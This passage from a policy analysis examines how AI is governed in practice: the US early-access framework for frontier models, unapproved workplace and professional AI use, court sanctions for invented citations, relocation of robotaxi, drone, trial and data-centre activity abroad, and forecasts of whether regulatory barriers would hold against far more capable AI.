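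A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and courts seldom reach a final judgment that fast. An official who imposes a legally doubtful restriction and lifts it within weeks may never have to defend it in court, even though the company has already changed its product.

### Early access or a licence

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order on how the government should learn about powerful models. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

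1. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order calls all of this voluntary and rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The 30 days limit how long the government looks at a model before trusted partners get it. The order sets no deadline for the later public release.

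OpenAI launched next, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the two episodes prove the process is voluntary in name only, and that no developer will refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), goes further and describes officials choosing which companies may use new models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases.

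The Congressional Research Service had the opposite concern, that a voluntary scheme would miss dangerous models if major developers declined to join. Both concerns are reasonable, because the order contains no penalty and the government showed with the export letter that it could impose one by other means.

The order creates no legal licensing requirement, since a developer that releases a model without asking breaks none of its rules. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory system that had no statute behind it. But a company that can't tolerate weeks offline has good reason to ask first, so in practice the framework is an approval step for the largest developers. It also lacks features of a proper licence, such as a published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal. The administration had finished the framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration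 finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had still not released it when Conner (2026) wrote about it in October in *The Many Open Questions*.

Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces count as one opinion. Other critics object to the process for different reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, under a statute with clear rules. The best test of whether developers are free to refuse would be for one to release a covered model without offering early access, and none seems to have tried.

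### From trigger to effect

The table puts these cases beside two restrictions on driverless cars, in order of speed.

| Case | Trigger | Instrument | Days to effect | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release, 9 June 2026 | Export letter to one company | 3 | Lifted after 18 days |
| Waymo barred from California freeways | Cars enter a closure, 5 November 2026 | Restriction of a permit | 6 | No date set for ending it |
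| Cruise loses its California permits | Crash, 2 October 2023 | Suspension of permits | 22 | Yes, and the service closed |
| Medicare pays for telehealth at home | Emergency declared, 31 January 2020 | Statute and waiver | 46 | Yes, extended to the end of 2027 |
| FDA waives clearance for psychiatric software | Emergency declared, 31 January 2020 | Decision not to enforce | 74 | Lapsed in 2023 |
| US early-access framework | Anthropic announces Mythos, 7 April 2026 | Executive order | 56 to the order, about 120 to the framework | In place, unpublished |
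| Colorado replaces its AI Act | Federal order, 11 December 2025 | State statute | 154 to signature | Yes, so far |
| EU delays its high-risk duties | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | EU regulation | 250 | Until December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Federal order, 11 December 2025 | Executive order and lawsuits | No ruling or statute after 353 | Not applicable |

The three fastest changes are all restrictions. An official can use existing powers to stop one company after a single incident. Relaxing a rule for a whole industry usually requires deciding what will replace it and persuading a legislature. Medicare's change, which took 46 days, was an exception prompted by a pandemic. Where competition was the only pressure, successful changes took at least five months.

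How quickly a rule changes is a poor predictor of how long the change lasts. The telehealth payments were meant to be temporary but are now in their seventh year, while the export letter lasted less than three weeks. How long a change lasts seems to depend more on whether people come to rely on it than on which legal instrument created it.

The day counts depend on which event they start from. Medicare acted 46 days after the health emergency began, but only 4 days after the president declared a national emergency on 13 March. The EU's delay took 250 days counted from the proposal, or about 21 months counted from October 2024, when European leaders called for urgent work on competitiveness. The federal order may not have triggered Colorado's change at all.

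The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because a rule that never changed has no date to put in the table. Only the last row records a failure to change a rule. Congress has been considering a national law for driverless cars since 2017, and most of the licensing rules that keep AI out of medicine and law did not change during the same years of crisis and competition. A fair sample would start from a list of rules and count how many changed within, say, two years of a shock. It would probably show that rules change much more slowly than these nine cases suggest.

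## Informal use that bypasses the rules

People don't always wait for the rules to change. An office worker whose employer blocks ChatGPT can open it on her phone, and a tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask it about an eviction notice. Shadow use, meaning use without the required approval, takes three main forms:

- employees use tools that their employer hasn't approved
- licensed professionals use AI in their work without telling the patient, client or court
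- members of the public ask a chatbot for advice instead of going to a licensed professional

Employees who use AI informally usually break a company policy rather than a law. Professionals may break a duty to disclose their use, where one exists. Members of the public generally break no rule by asking a chatbot a question, though Nippon Life v. OpenAI may test whether the developer breaks one when the chatbot answers.

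### How many employees use unapproved tools

Surveys put the share of workers who use AI informally anywhere from a third to three quarters, largely because they ask different questions. Lenovo, a computer maker, surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries and found that up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department (Human Resources Director, *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). In May 2026, 76 percent of 1,020 employees said they used AI tools they had found for themselves (Human Resources Director, *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*). That figure must include many people whose employers don't mind, since 52 percent of the same group said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones.

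Other results fall in between. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved AI tools every month. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned ones. Cybernews, a security news site, surveyed 1,003 employed Americans in August 2025, and 59 percent said they used unapproved AI tools for work.

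Many workers use unapproved tools openly. In the Cybernews survey, 57 percent said their direct manager knew about the unapproved tools and supported their use, according to MarketingProfs. If that is 57 percent of the users, only about a quarter of all the workers surveyed used a tool without their manager's support. Among executives and senior managers, 93 percent used unapproved tools, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. The people best placed to get a tool approved are therefore among the most likely to use an unapproved one, which suggests that some shadow use is accepted in practice but not yet formally approved.

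These surveys can understate or overstate AI use. Workers who fear punishment may deny using it, while people who answer online surveys are probably keener on software than average. Many sponsors also sell something the results help to promote.

### What the 81 percent figure for doctors includes

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 81 percent of physicians reported any awareness or use of AI in their practice. That total includes 9 percent who weren't sure what their practice offered. The other 72 percent of the 1,342 who answered the question used AI for at least one of 17 listed purposes. The AMA's 2024 figure of 66 percent likewise included 18 percent who weren't sure, so actual use that year was 48 percent.

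The AMA doesn't report how much of this use was approved. The best estimate comes from a December 2025 survey of 518 health staff, in which 15 percent of doctors admitted using an unauthorised tool, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. If 72 percent of doctors use AI, as the AMA found, that would be about one in five of those who do. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents and the smaller one included only 256 healthcare providers (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Wolters Kluwer, which commissioned the smaller survey, also sells AI tools to hospitals. One in ten of all its respondents had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care.

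Some of these doctors may not know they are breaking a rule. Peter Bonis, a Wolters Kluwer executive, suggests that clinicians who know their employer's policy on AI note-taking software may wrongly assume they know its policy on AI in general, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

Patients often can't tell when AI has been used either. California requires clinics to disclose when generative AI has written a message about a patient's health, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.

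### Officials who use AI without permission

Government staff may wait months for an AI tool to receive an authorization to operate, while they can use a free chatbot immediately. Thomson Reuters names slow purchasing as one of the main causes of unapproved AI use in the public sector. Good survey evidence on officials is scarce, but courts have exposed several cases.

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings that their staff had drafted with help from ChatGPT and Perplexity. One of the staff was an intern who had broken the judge's policy. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a murder case because of invented citations, and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin's database of such cases lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as having used AI.

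A ban on chatbots wouldn't necessarily keep AI output out of legal work, because search engines also show AI answers and an employer can hardly forbid web searches. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a case that doesn't exist, apparently taken from an AI answer at the top of an internet search.

### What the public asks chatbots

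The best data on health questions come from OpenAI's logs. The company reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, and that these questions make up over 5 percent of all messages. About seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, so many people are probably asking when they couldn't have seen a doctor. Logs avoid the problem of faulty memory, but they don't record who went on to see a doctor.

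Doctors can't fill that gap. In the AMA survey, 30 percent guessed that most of their patients use AI for health questions, but only 8 percent said most patients tell them about it.

People with access to a good model can still get bad advice. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. Users often left out important details or didn't act on correct suggestions. Newer models may ask better questions, but unlike a doctor, they can't examine the patient.

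### More lawsuits from people without lawyers

Legal questions are harder to count in chatbot logs, but their effects show up in court records. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners.

| Cases in which someone had no lawyer | Before capable chatbots | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of federal civil cases | About 11% | 16.8% |
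| Cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |

A docket entry is any recorded step in a case, such as a motion, a response or an order. Both the number of these cases and the activity in each have grown, so by mid-2025 an average court had 158 percent more entries from them than before. Cases still took about as long to finish as they used to.

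Almost all of the increase came from people bringing lawsuits rather than defending against them. It was concentrated in simpler cases, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and was almost absent in patent and securities fraud cases. One would expect this pattern if AI had made complaints easier to write. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. The share with AI-written text rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026, and the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before that period.

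Neither this study nor a similar one, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026), can prove that AI caused the surge, because everyone got access to chatbots at once, leaving no comparison group. Cohen-Sasson's figures suggest that detectable AI drafting doesn't explain all of it. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 after, so about 35 percent of the later filings were additional. But among complaints not written on a court form, the share that read like AI writing rose by only 13.9 percentage points. The remaining growth may come from people who used AI for advice and then wrote their own complaints, or from something unrelated to AI.

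The complaints flagged as AI-written cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. There were too few judgments to compare win rates. About 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from people with no earlier case in the sample, compared with 70 percent of the rest, so serial litigants don't explain the pattern. AI may have encouraged people with weak claims to sue when they would otherwise have given up, as a lawyer might have advised. That could raise the dismissal rate even if AI didn't harm any particular case.

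### Invented citations and the penalties for them

Charlotin's database lists court decisions that address invented material from AI, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. He had found 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin doesn't think that is many. In October, Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 885 American entries involving people without lawyers. Even if all of those had come from federal civil cases filed in 2025, they would be only about 2 percent of the self-represented cases filed there that year. The true number of cases with invented material is higher, because the database includes only those in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it.

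The count has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though more decisions will probably turn up. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models.

This is good news for courts, but it removes the easiest way to detect undisclosed AI use. An opponent can find out in seconds that a case is invented, but catching a false description of a real case takes much longer because somebody has to read the case. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who had to correct false quotations in a brief he had revised with AI. He removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

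Lawyers account for a growing number of the American entries: 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October. Of these about 587 entries, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a financial one. The median financial sanction was $3,000. Many of the other entries ended in a warning. Oregon's appeals court has set fines of $500 to $1,000 for each invented citation, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*.

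A fine of $3,000 is a modest deterrent. If checking a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, skipping the check saves $600, so the fine alone outweighs the saving only if the chance of being fined is above 20 percent. The chance may be that high for invented cases but probably isn't for subtler errors. Public embarrassment and the risk of losing a licence are further deterrents, and a lawyer who hides the mistake usually faces a heavier penalty.

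### Signing without reading

The largest American penalty, $110,204, came from a family dispute over an Oregon winery, in which a lawyer from another state filed a brief with more than 20 false citations and quotations. Courts often require out-of-state lawyers to work with a local one. The local lawyer in this case had not written the brief, but the judge ordered him or her to pay 15 percent of the other side's $94,704 in costs, or about $14,200, for failing to participate meaningfully, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). A Delaware judge was more lenient with a local lawyer who had received a filing at the last minute. The lawyer had broken the conduct rules but was spared the $3,000 fines imposed on two colleagues, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

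Courts can see who signed and check the result, but careless approval is harder to notice in other fields. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had flagged them for rejection. Cigna disputed this account of its process. If ProPublica's account is accurate, human sign-off hardly slowed the software. For a task that used to take 20 minutes, a two-minute check limits the speed-up to tenfold, while a 1.2-second check would allow a thousandfold speed-up.

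Even people who are trying to be careful miss many AI errors. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82 percent of the time when the rating was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. In a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, some of which contained planted errors. Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

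These are small studies in artificial settings, and the participants may have taken less care than they would with real patients. But real reviewers are busier and encounter fewer errors, which gives them less reason to stay alert. Output from approved tools also needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found specialist legal research tools gave false answers 17 to 33 percent of the time, although the tools have changed since then.

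### What a chatbot still can't do for its user

Informal use of AI can supply advice, drafts and analysis, but not acts that have legal effect. A chatbot can tell a patient which antibiotic probably suits her infection, but a pharmacy won't dispense it without a valid prescription. It can calculate the load on a beam, but a building department that requires an engineer's seal won't accept drawings without one. A health insurer pays for care under a provider's billing number, which a chatbot doesn't have.

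Credential requirements work because someone else checks for the credential. When no one does, as when people represent themselves in court, AI advice is enough for them to do the whole job. Professionals also weaken these requirements when they sign off on AI output without judging it themselves. If a doctor copies a chatbot's recommendation into a prescription without thinking about it, the prescription looks ordinary to the pharmacist.

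A closed computer system doesn't always prevent unapproved AI use, because an employee can let an AI tool work through her own account. In a survey of 2,000 British and American employees by the security company BlackFog, about 51 percent said they had connected AI tools to other systems without their IT department's approval, according to Digitalisation World's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace*.

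### Do bans and approved tools change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether informal use makes bans ineffective. When Italy's data protection regulator had ChatGPT blocked in April 2023, the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days, according to a study by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky. Output then recovered as people found ways around the block, including virtual private networks. Programmers are unusually good at this, so a ban's effect might last longer in another profession.

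Workers seem more likely to use AI chatbots when their employers encourage it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations and found that 83 percent used chatbots where the employer encouraged it, compared with 47 percent where it didn't. Some of this difference may arise because companies whose staff are already keen on AI are more likely to encourage its use, but many workers evidently hold back without encouragement.

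Approved tools also draw people away from unapproved ones. Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' network traffic, reported in January 2026 that the share of workplace AI users who relied on personal accounts or apps had fallen from 78 to 47 percent in a year, while the share with employer-managed accounts had risen from 25 to 62 percent. These figures come from logs rather than survey answers, but they exclude anyone who uses a private phone, and Netskope's customers probably watch their staff more closely than most companies do. In the BlackFog survey, 63 percent of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. Supplying a good tool removes that justification, but Hale reports that half of workers still use unapproved tools each month, even as companies bring in more AI, which suggests that it doesn't end the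 practice.

Formal barriers also limit what an organisation can do with the time its staff save. A hospital whose doctors secretly paste notes into a chatbot can't train them to do it well, measure the errors or plan staffing around it. Much of the benefit goes to the doctor who finishes early, and the hospital still employs as many doctors as before.

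## Moving AI activity to places with lighter rules

A company that can't use AI openly in its home country may be able to use it elsewhere. Whether the home country's rules still apply depends on where the regulated act legally takes place, which could be where the software runs, where the company has its offices, or where the patient, road or court is.

### Where the act takes place

Most licences and permits depend on where the AI is used. The driverless-car rule in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* covers vehicles in autonomous mode "on public roads in California". A Shanghai company therefore needs a California permit to drive in San Francisco, but a San Francisco company doesn't need one to drive in Nevada. Where the software was trained makes no difference.

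Medicine usually works the same way. In the 2000s, US hospitals began sending night-time scans to American radiologists in Sydney, where it was daytime. The radiologists still needed licences from the states where the patients were. Medicare doesn't pay for services that doctors perform abroad, so a radiologist in the United States usually read the scan again in the morning and gave the official reading.

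An activity can move if its product can come back and home law regulates only how people use that product.

| Activity | What comes back | Can it move? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, analysis, back-office work | Files | Yes, unless the data must stay at home |
| Training a model | The model | Yes, if the chips can go there |
| An early drug trial | Data on safety and dosing | Yes, if the home regulator accepts the data |
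| Treating a patient | Nothing | Only if the patient travels |
| Driving passengers in a city | Nothing | No |
| Appearing in court | Nothing | No |

*As Politicians Argue About China, US Patients Find Cutting-Edge Treatment There* (Allen, 2026) describes Americans who went to China for care. The trip may be worthwhile for a serious illness, but patients won't travel that far to renew a prescription.

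### Robotaxis in the Gulf, Europe and Singapore

A robotaxi company that launches in Dubai gains a new market but still can't carry passengers in Boston. Baidu's Apollo Go began commercial service in Dubai in March 2026, and WeRide, another Chinese company, had more than 200 robotaxis across the Middle East by September, according to Xia's (2026) *Letter from Mideast*, written for China's state news agency. If each car gave 20 rides a day, 200 cars would provide 28,000 rides a week, about a twentieth of Waymo's US total.

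Baidu's manager in the Emirates credits modern infrastructure, efficient regulation and strong demand. He has reason to flatter his regulator, but cost savings are a less likely explanation, because Dubai's taxi drivers are mostly migrants on modest pay and replacing one saves less than it would in San Francisco. The city also wants a quarter of all trips to be "smart and driverless" by 2030, so its government is an eager partner.

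Chinese companies have another reason to look abroad. A US rule from January 2025 bars connected cars with Chinese automated-driving software, starting with model year 2027. For these companies, Dubai is more a replacement for the US market, which they can't enter, than a way to avoid strict American permits.

In Europe, market size seems to matter more than light rules. On 2 June 2026, WeRide and Uber announced a service in Madrid, which would be WeRide's 12th robotaxi city (Gasgoo, *WeRide Partners with Uber to Enter Spain*, 2026). WeRide obtained a Spanish licence in September and planned to launch by the end of the year (Monika, *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*, 2026). The two companies' Zurich service also needs regulatory clearance (Gasgoo, *Zurich Gives Green Light to Robotaxis*, 2026).

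Waymo has a large home market, and it too is expanding abroad. In September it announced an expansion to Singapore (Moon, 2026, *Waymo is expanding to Singapore*). In Germany it is starting with mapping and tests with specialists at the wheel (AFP, 2026, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*). Waymo prepares for new American cities in much the same way, so German law may not be the reason for the slow start.

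### Medical AI abroad

In 2025 the Shanghai company Synyi AI opened a trial clinic in eastern Saudi Arabia with a local hospital group. Its software questions patients and proposes a diagnosis and treatment for about 30 respiratory illnesses. Chinese rules forbid AI from generating prescriptions automatically, which may have made a foreign site attractive. But a doctor still approves every treatment plan at the Saudi clinic. Utah's pilots are meant to go further toward removing human sign-off.

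Europe has gone further in one narrow area. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European approval for software that issues final reports, without a radiologist, on chest X-rays it classifies as normal. An American hospital can't avoid American rules by sending X-rays to Lithuania, because the patients and their insurers are still in the United States.

### Drone delivery began in Rwanda

Zipline, a Californian company, has delivered emergency blood by drone in Rwanda since 2016 (Tanis, 2026, *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare*). American rules at the time generally required a drone's operator to keep it in sight, which ruled out long deliveries. Besides lighter rules, Rwanda offered a stronger business case, because its mountain roads were slow and its government could sign one contract for the whole country.

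Zipline is still growing in Africa. A deal in Côte d'Ivoire will support deliveries of health supplies to a third of the country's population (Onukwue, 2026, *Zipline inks Côte d’Ivoire deal to expand drone delivery*). But its largest plans are now in the United States, where it wants permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). At that rate, it would take about 19 days to match the 2.5 million deliveries Zipline had made in total by July 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*). Rwanda let Zipline start early, but the company still needs FAA approval to reach its biggest market.

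### Early drug trials leave the United States

Early drug trials are the clearest case of an activity moving between countries. Most don't involve AI, although Insilico Medicine tested rentosertib, a lung drug it designed with AI, in Australia, New Zealand and China. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's plan to win trials back, reports that China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, overtook the American share in 2021.

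A Phase 1 trial takes seven months on average in China and 17 or more in the United States, and costs 32 to 52 percent less in China, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials*. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) gives nine months for China and up to two years for the United States.

Preparing for an American trial takes much longer than the FDA's formal review. A trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, a wait HHS considers comparable to China's and Australia's. But companies take an average of 380 days from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to submitting the application. Ethics review and contract negotiations can then add up to 13 months. In testimony to a House committee, Verst (2026) likewise said that the preparation drives first trials abroad.

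The FDA is partly responsible for that preparation. HHS concedes that the agency never clearly explained what a first trial requires, so companies ran months of unnecessary studies as a precaution. HHS thinks clearer requirements could save 6 to 12 months. A strict but clear rule may therefore drive away less work than a vague one. This is relevant to AI developers who can't tell whether their product is a medical device.

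Australia also offers a substantial tax incentive, and trials there can begin less than 70 days after the final protocol, according to DCRI (2026), a research institute at Duke University. But the overall gain is limited because only the first stage of testing moves. If a drug takes eight years to get from its first human trial to American approval, saving ten months shortens the wait by about a tenth.

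### Data centres across the border

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and did not resume until 2022. Many developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which had about 10 megawatts of capacity in 2021 and well over a gigawatt built or planned by 2024. Land and electricity are cheaper in Johor, but the timing suggests that Singapore's pause had a large effect.

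Local bans in the United States more often move a data center project to another county than to another country. OpenAI and its partners are helping to build a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts, but cheap energy and state money explain the location better than local bans do.

### American states compete too

In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. The permit cost only $150, so Uber was clearly avoiding the rule rather than the expense. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and the state then suspended Uber's tests.

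Driverless trucking also shifted to other states. California banned driverless trucks from its roads until April 2026 and had by then lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. To deploy in California, a developer must now complete 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Only 100,000 miles of each have to be in the state, so a company can do four-fifths of the required testing elsewhere.

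### Crossing the border without moving

Some of the remote assistants for Waymo's American cars work in the Philippines. Remote assistants answer requests for guidance from cars in confusing situations, but they don't steer or brake. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. None of the other six companies in the senator's inquiry used overseas assistants.

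Waymo probably saves little by using remote assistants in the Philippines. It has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. It gave 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, so this amounts to less than two minutes of staff time per ride. If Philippine staff cost $20 an hour less and did half the work, Waymo would save about 30 cents a ride. It could afford to move the jobs to the US if Congress required it.

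Senator Markey, a Democratic critic of the industry, considers remote assistance from overseas dangerous. Messages between a car and overseas staff take 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for domestic staff. At 25 miles an hour, a car moves about a metre in the extra tenth of a second. That delay would matter a great deal if staff were steering the car, but much less if they were answering a question. A Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. Markey's office doesn't say where the assistant was, so the incident is evidence about remote assistance in general, not about placing it overseas.

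No federal standard covers remote assistants. The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote assistants for driverless trucks to be located in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). California sets licensing and training requirements for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

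A foreign company can also offer a chatbot to a country's users without opening an office there. In January 2025 Italy's data protection regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek told the regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. People can get around a block, as Italian programmers did with ChatGPT in 2023. They can also download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers, which leaves no foreign service to block.

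Other companies stay where they are and change what they say the product is for. FDA device review depends on intended use, so a company may avoid it by selling "wellness" or "information" instead of diagnosis, as long as the agency accepts the label. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes fitness bands, that its blood pressure feature was a medical device whatever the company called it. Six months later, new FDA guidance allowed some wearables to estimate blood pressure as wellness products.

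### Rules that reach across borders

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU or whose system produces output for use there, wherever the company is based. For example, it covers a Texas firm that uses servers in Virginia to rank job applicants for a Paris employer. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the Act will work against a company with no European office or assets.

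Data rules can prevent companies from moving even data analysis abroad. China requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal data they collect in China within the country. Since April 2025 the United States has barred or restricted deals that give Chinese companies access to the health data of more than 10,000 Americans.

Export controls also limit where companies can train models. The Abu Dhabi campus needs American licences for its advanced chips, so the United States can slow the project without authority over the site. Renting chips abroad is harder to stop, because the US government has generally not treated remote use as an export. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of data on hard drives in their suitcases, to train a model on rented servers with American chips.

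Buyers and insurers at home can discourage companies from moving AI activity abroad as effectively as laws can. A foreign clinic can legally treat an American visitor, but Medicare generally won't pay for the treatment. Insurers often limit liability policies to named countries, so a company that serves patients across a border may need separate cover.

### Whether success elsewhere opens the home market

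Evidence from other places has sometimes changed a home regulator's decision.

| Evidence from elsewhere | Decision at home | Did the market open? |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless truck miles in other states | California counts up to 800,000 of the required million | Yes, for companies that finish the rest |
| Faster early trials in China and Australia | FDA launched a quicker route in September 2026 | Partly, as a pilot |
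| Zipline's flights in Rwanda from 2016 | FAA allowed flights beyond the operator's sight in 2023 | Yes, after seven years |
| A lung cancer drug trial run only in China | FDA refused approval in 2022 | No |
| Sweden's mammography trial | Congress has a bill but hasn't changed the law | Not yet |
| Waymo's safety record in other cities | New York and Massachusetts dropped their plans | No |

Lost business may have mattered as much as evidence in the first two cases. The FDA's new route pairs drugmakers with research institutions, and officials openly present it as an answer to China (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). In Zipline's case, it is hard to tell how much the African flights counted, because the company had also been flying in the United States.

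In all three successes, an agency could act without a new statute, and the main question was whether the activity was safe. But in New York and Massachusetts, unions were defending jobs, and a good safety record in Phoenix is not relevant to that objection.

Foreign evidence also has to be relevant to the decision the home regulator is making. The FDA refused the lung cancer drug because patients and treatment in the Chinese trial differed too much from those in America. Its officials have since promised to check more closely whether foreign data are "reliable, inspectable, and ethically derived", according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*. Doctors remained involved in both the Swedish trial and the Saudi clinic, so neither can show American regulators whether software is safe without a doctor.

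## Whether the barriers would hold against much more capable AI

Most of the AI that these barriers have kept out so far still needs some supervision. Keeping out a system that did almost every job better than people would mean giving up far greater benefits, and forecasters disagree about whether governments would accept that.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect institutions to determine how quickly AI transforms the economy. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit, so they expect the transformation to take decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* lists regulation among these limits, along with building products and reorganising how people work.

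The most important claim about very capable AI in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is that many limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If a model designed a perfect drug in an afternoon, patients would still have to take it for months before anyone knew it worked. The guide also cites air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

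Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast covers AI far more advanced than today's, but not superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually defined. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI is deployed, but they also criticise people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed. They ask, for instance, whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing. This makes their view harder to test, because quick reform by governments would follow their advice but also be evidence against their forecast.

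A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep following the path of past technologies. This objection is fair, since both sides can explain a slow start in medicine and law. We therefore can't tell from the record to date which side is right.

### Zones without red tape

In *AI 2027*, a scenario written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagine governments lifting regulatory barriers. In the "race" ending, one of two, superintelligent AI advises the most powerful US officials by the end of 2027. During 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of losing, create special economic zones where AI plans production and "red tape is waived". By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month.

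Some barriers remain even in this scenario. New drugs move through the FDA faster than ever but still at an "excruciatingly slow" speed, and the Pentagon's purchasing process delays its early use of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview that if people kept AI under control, most lives might stay largely the same, with zones full of robot factories nearby (The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025).

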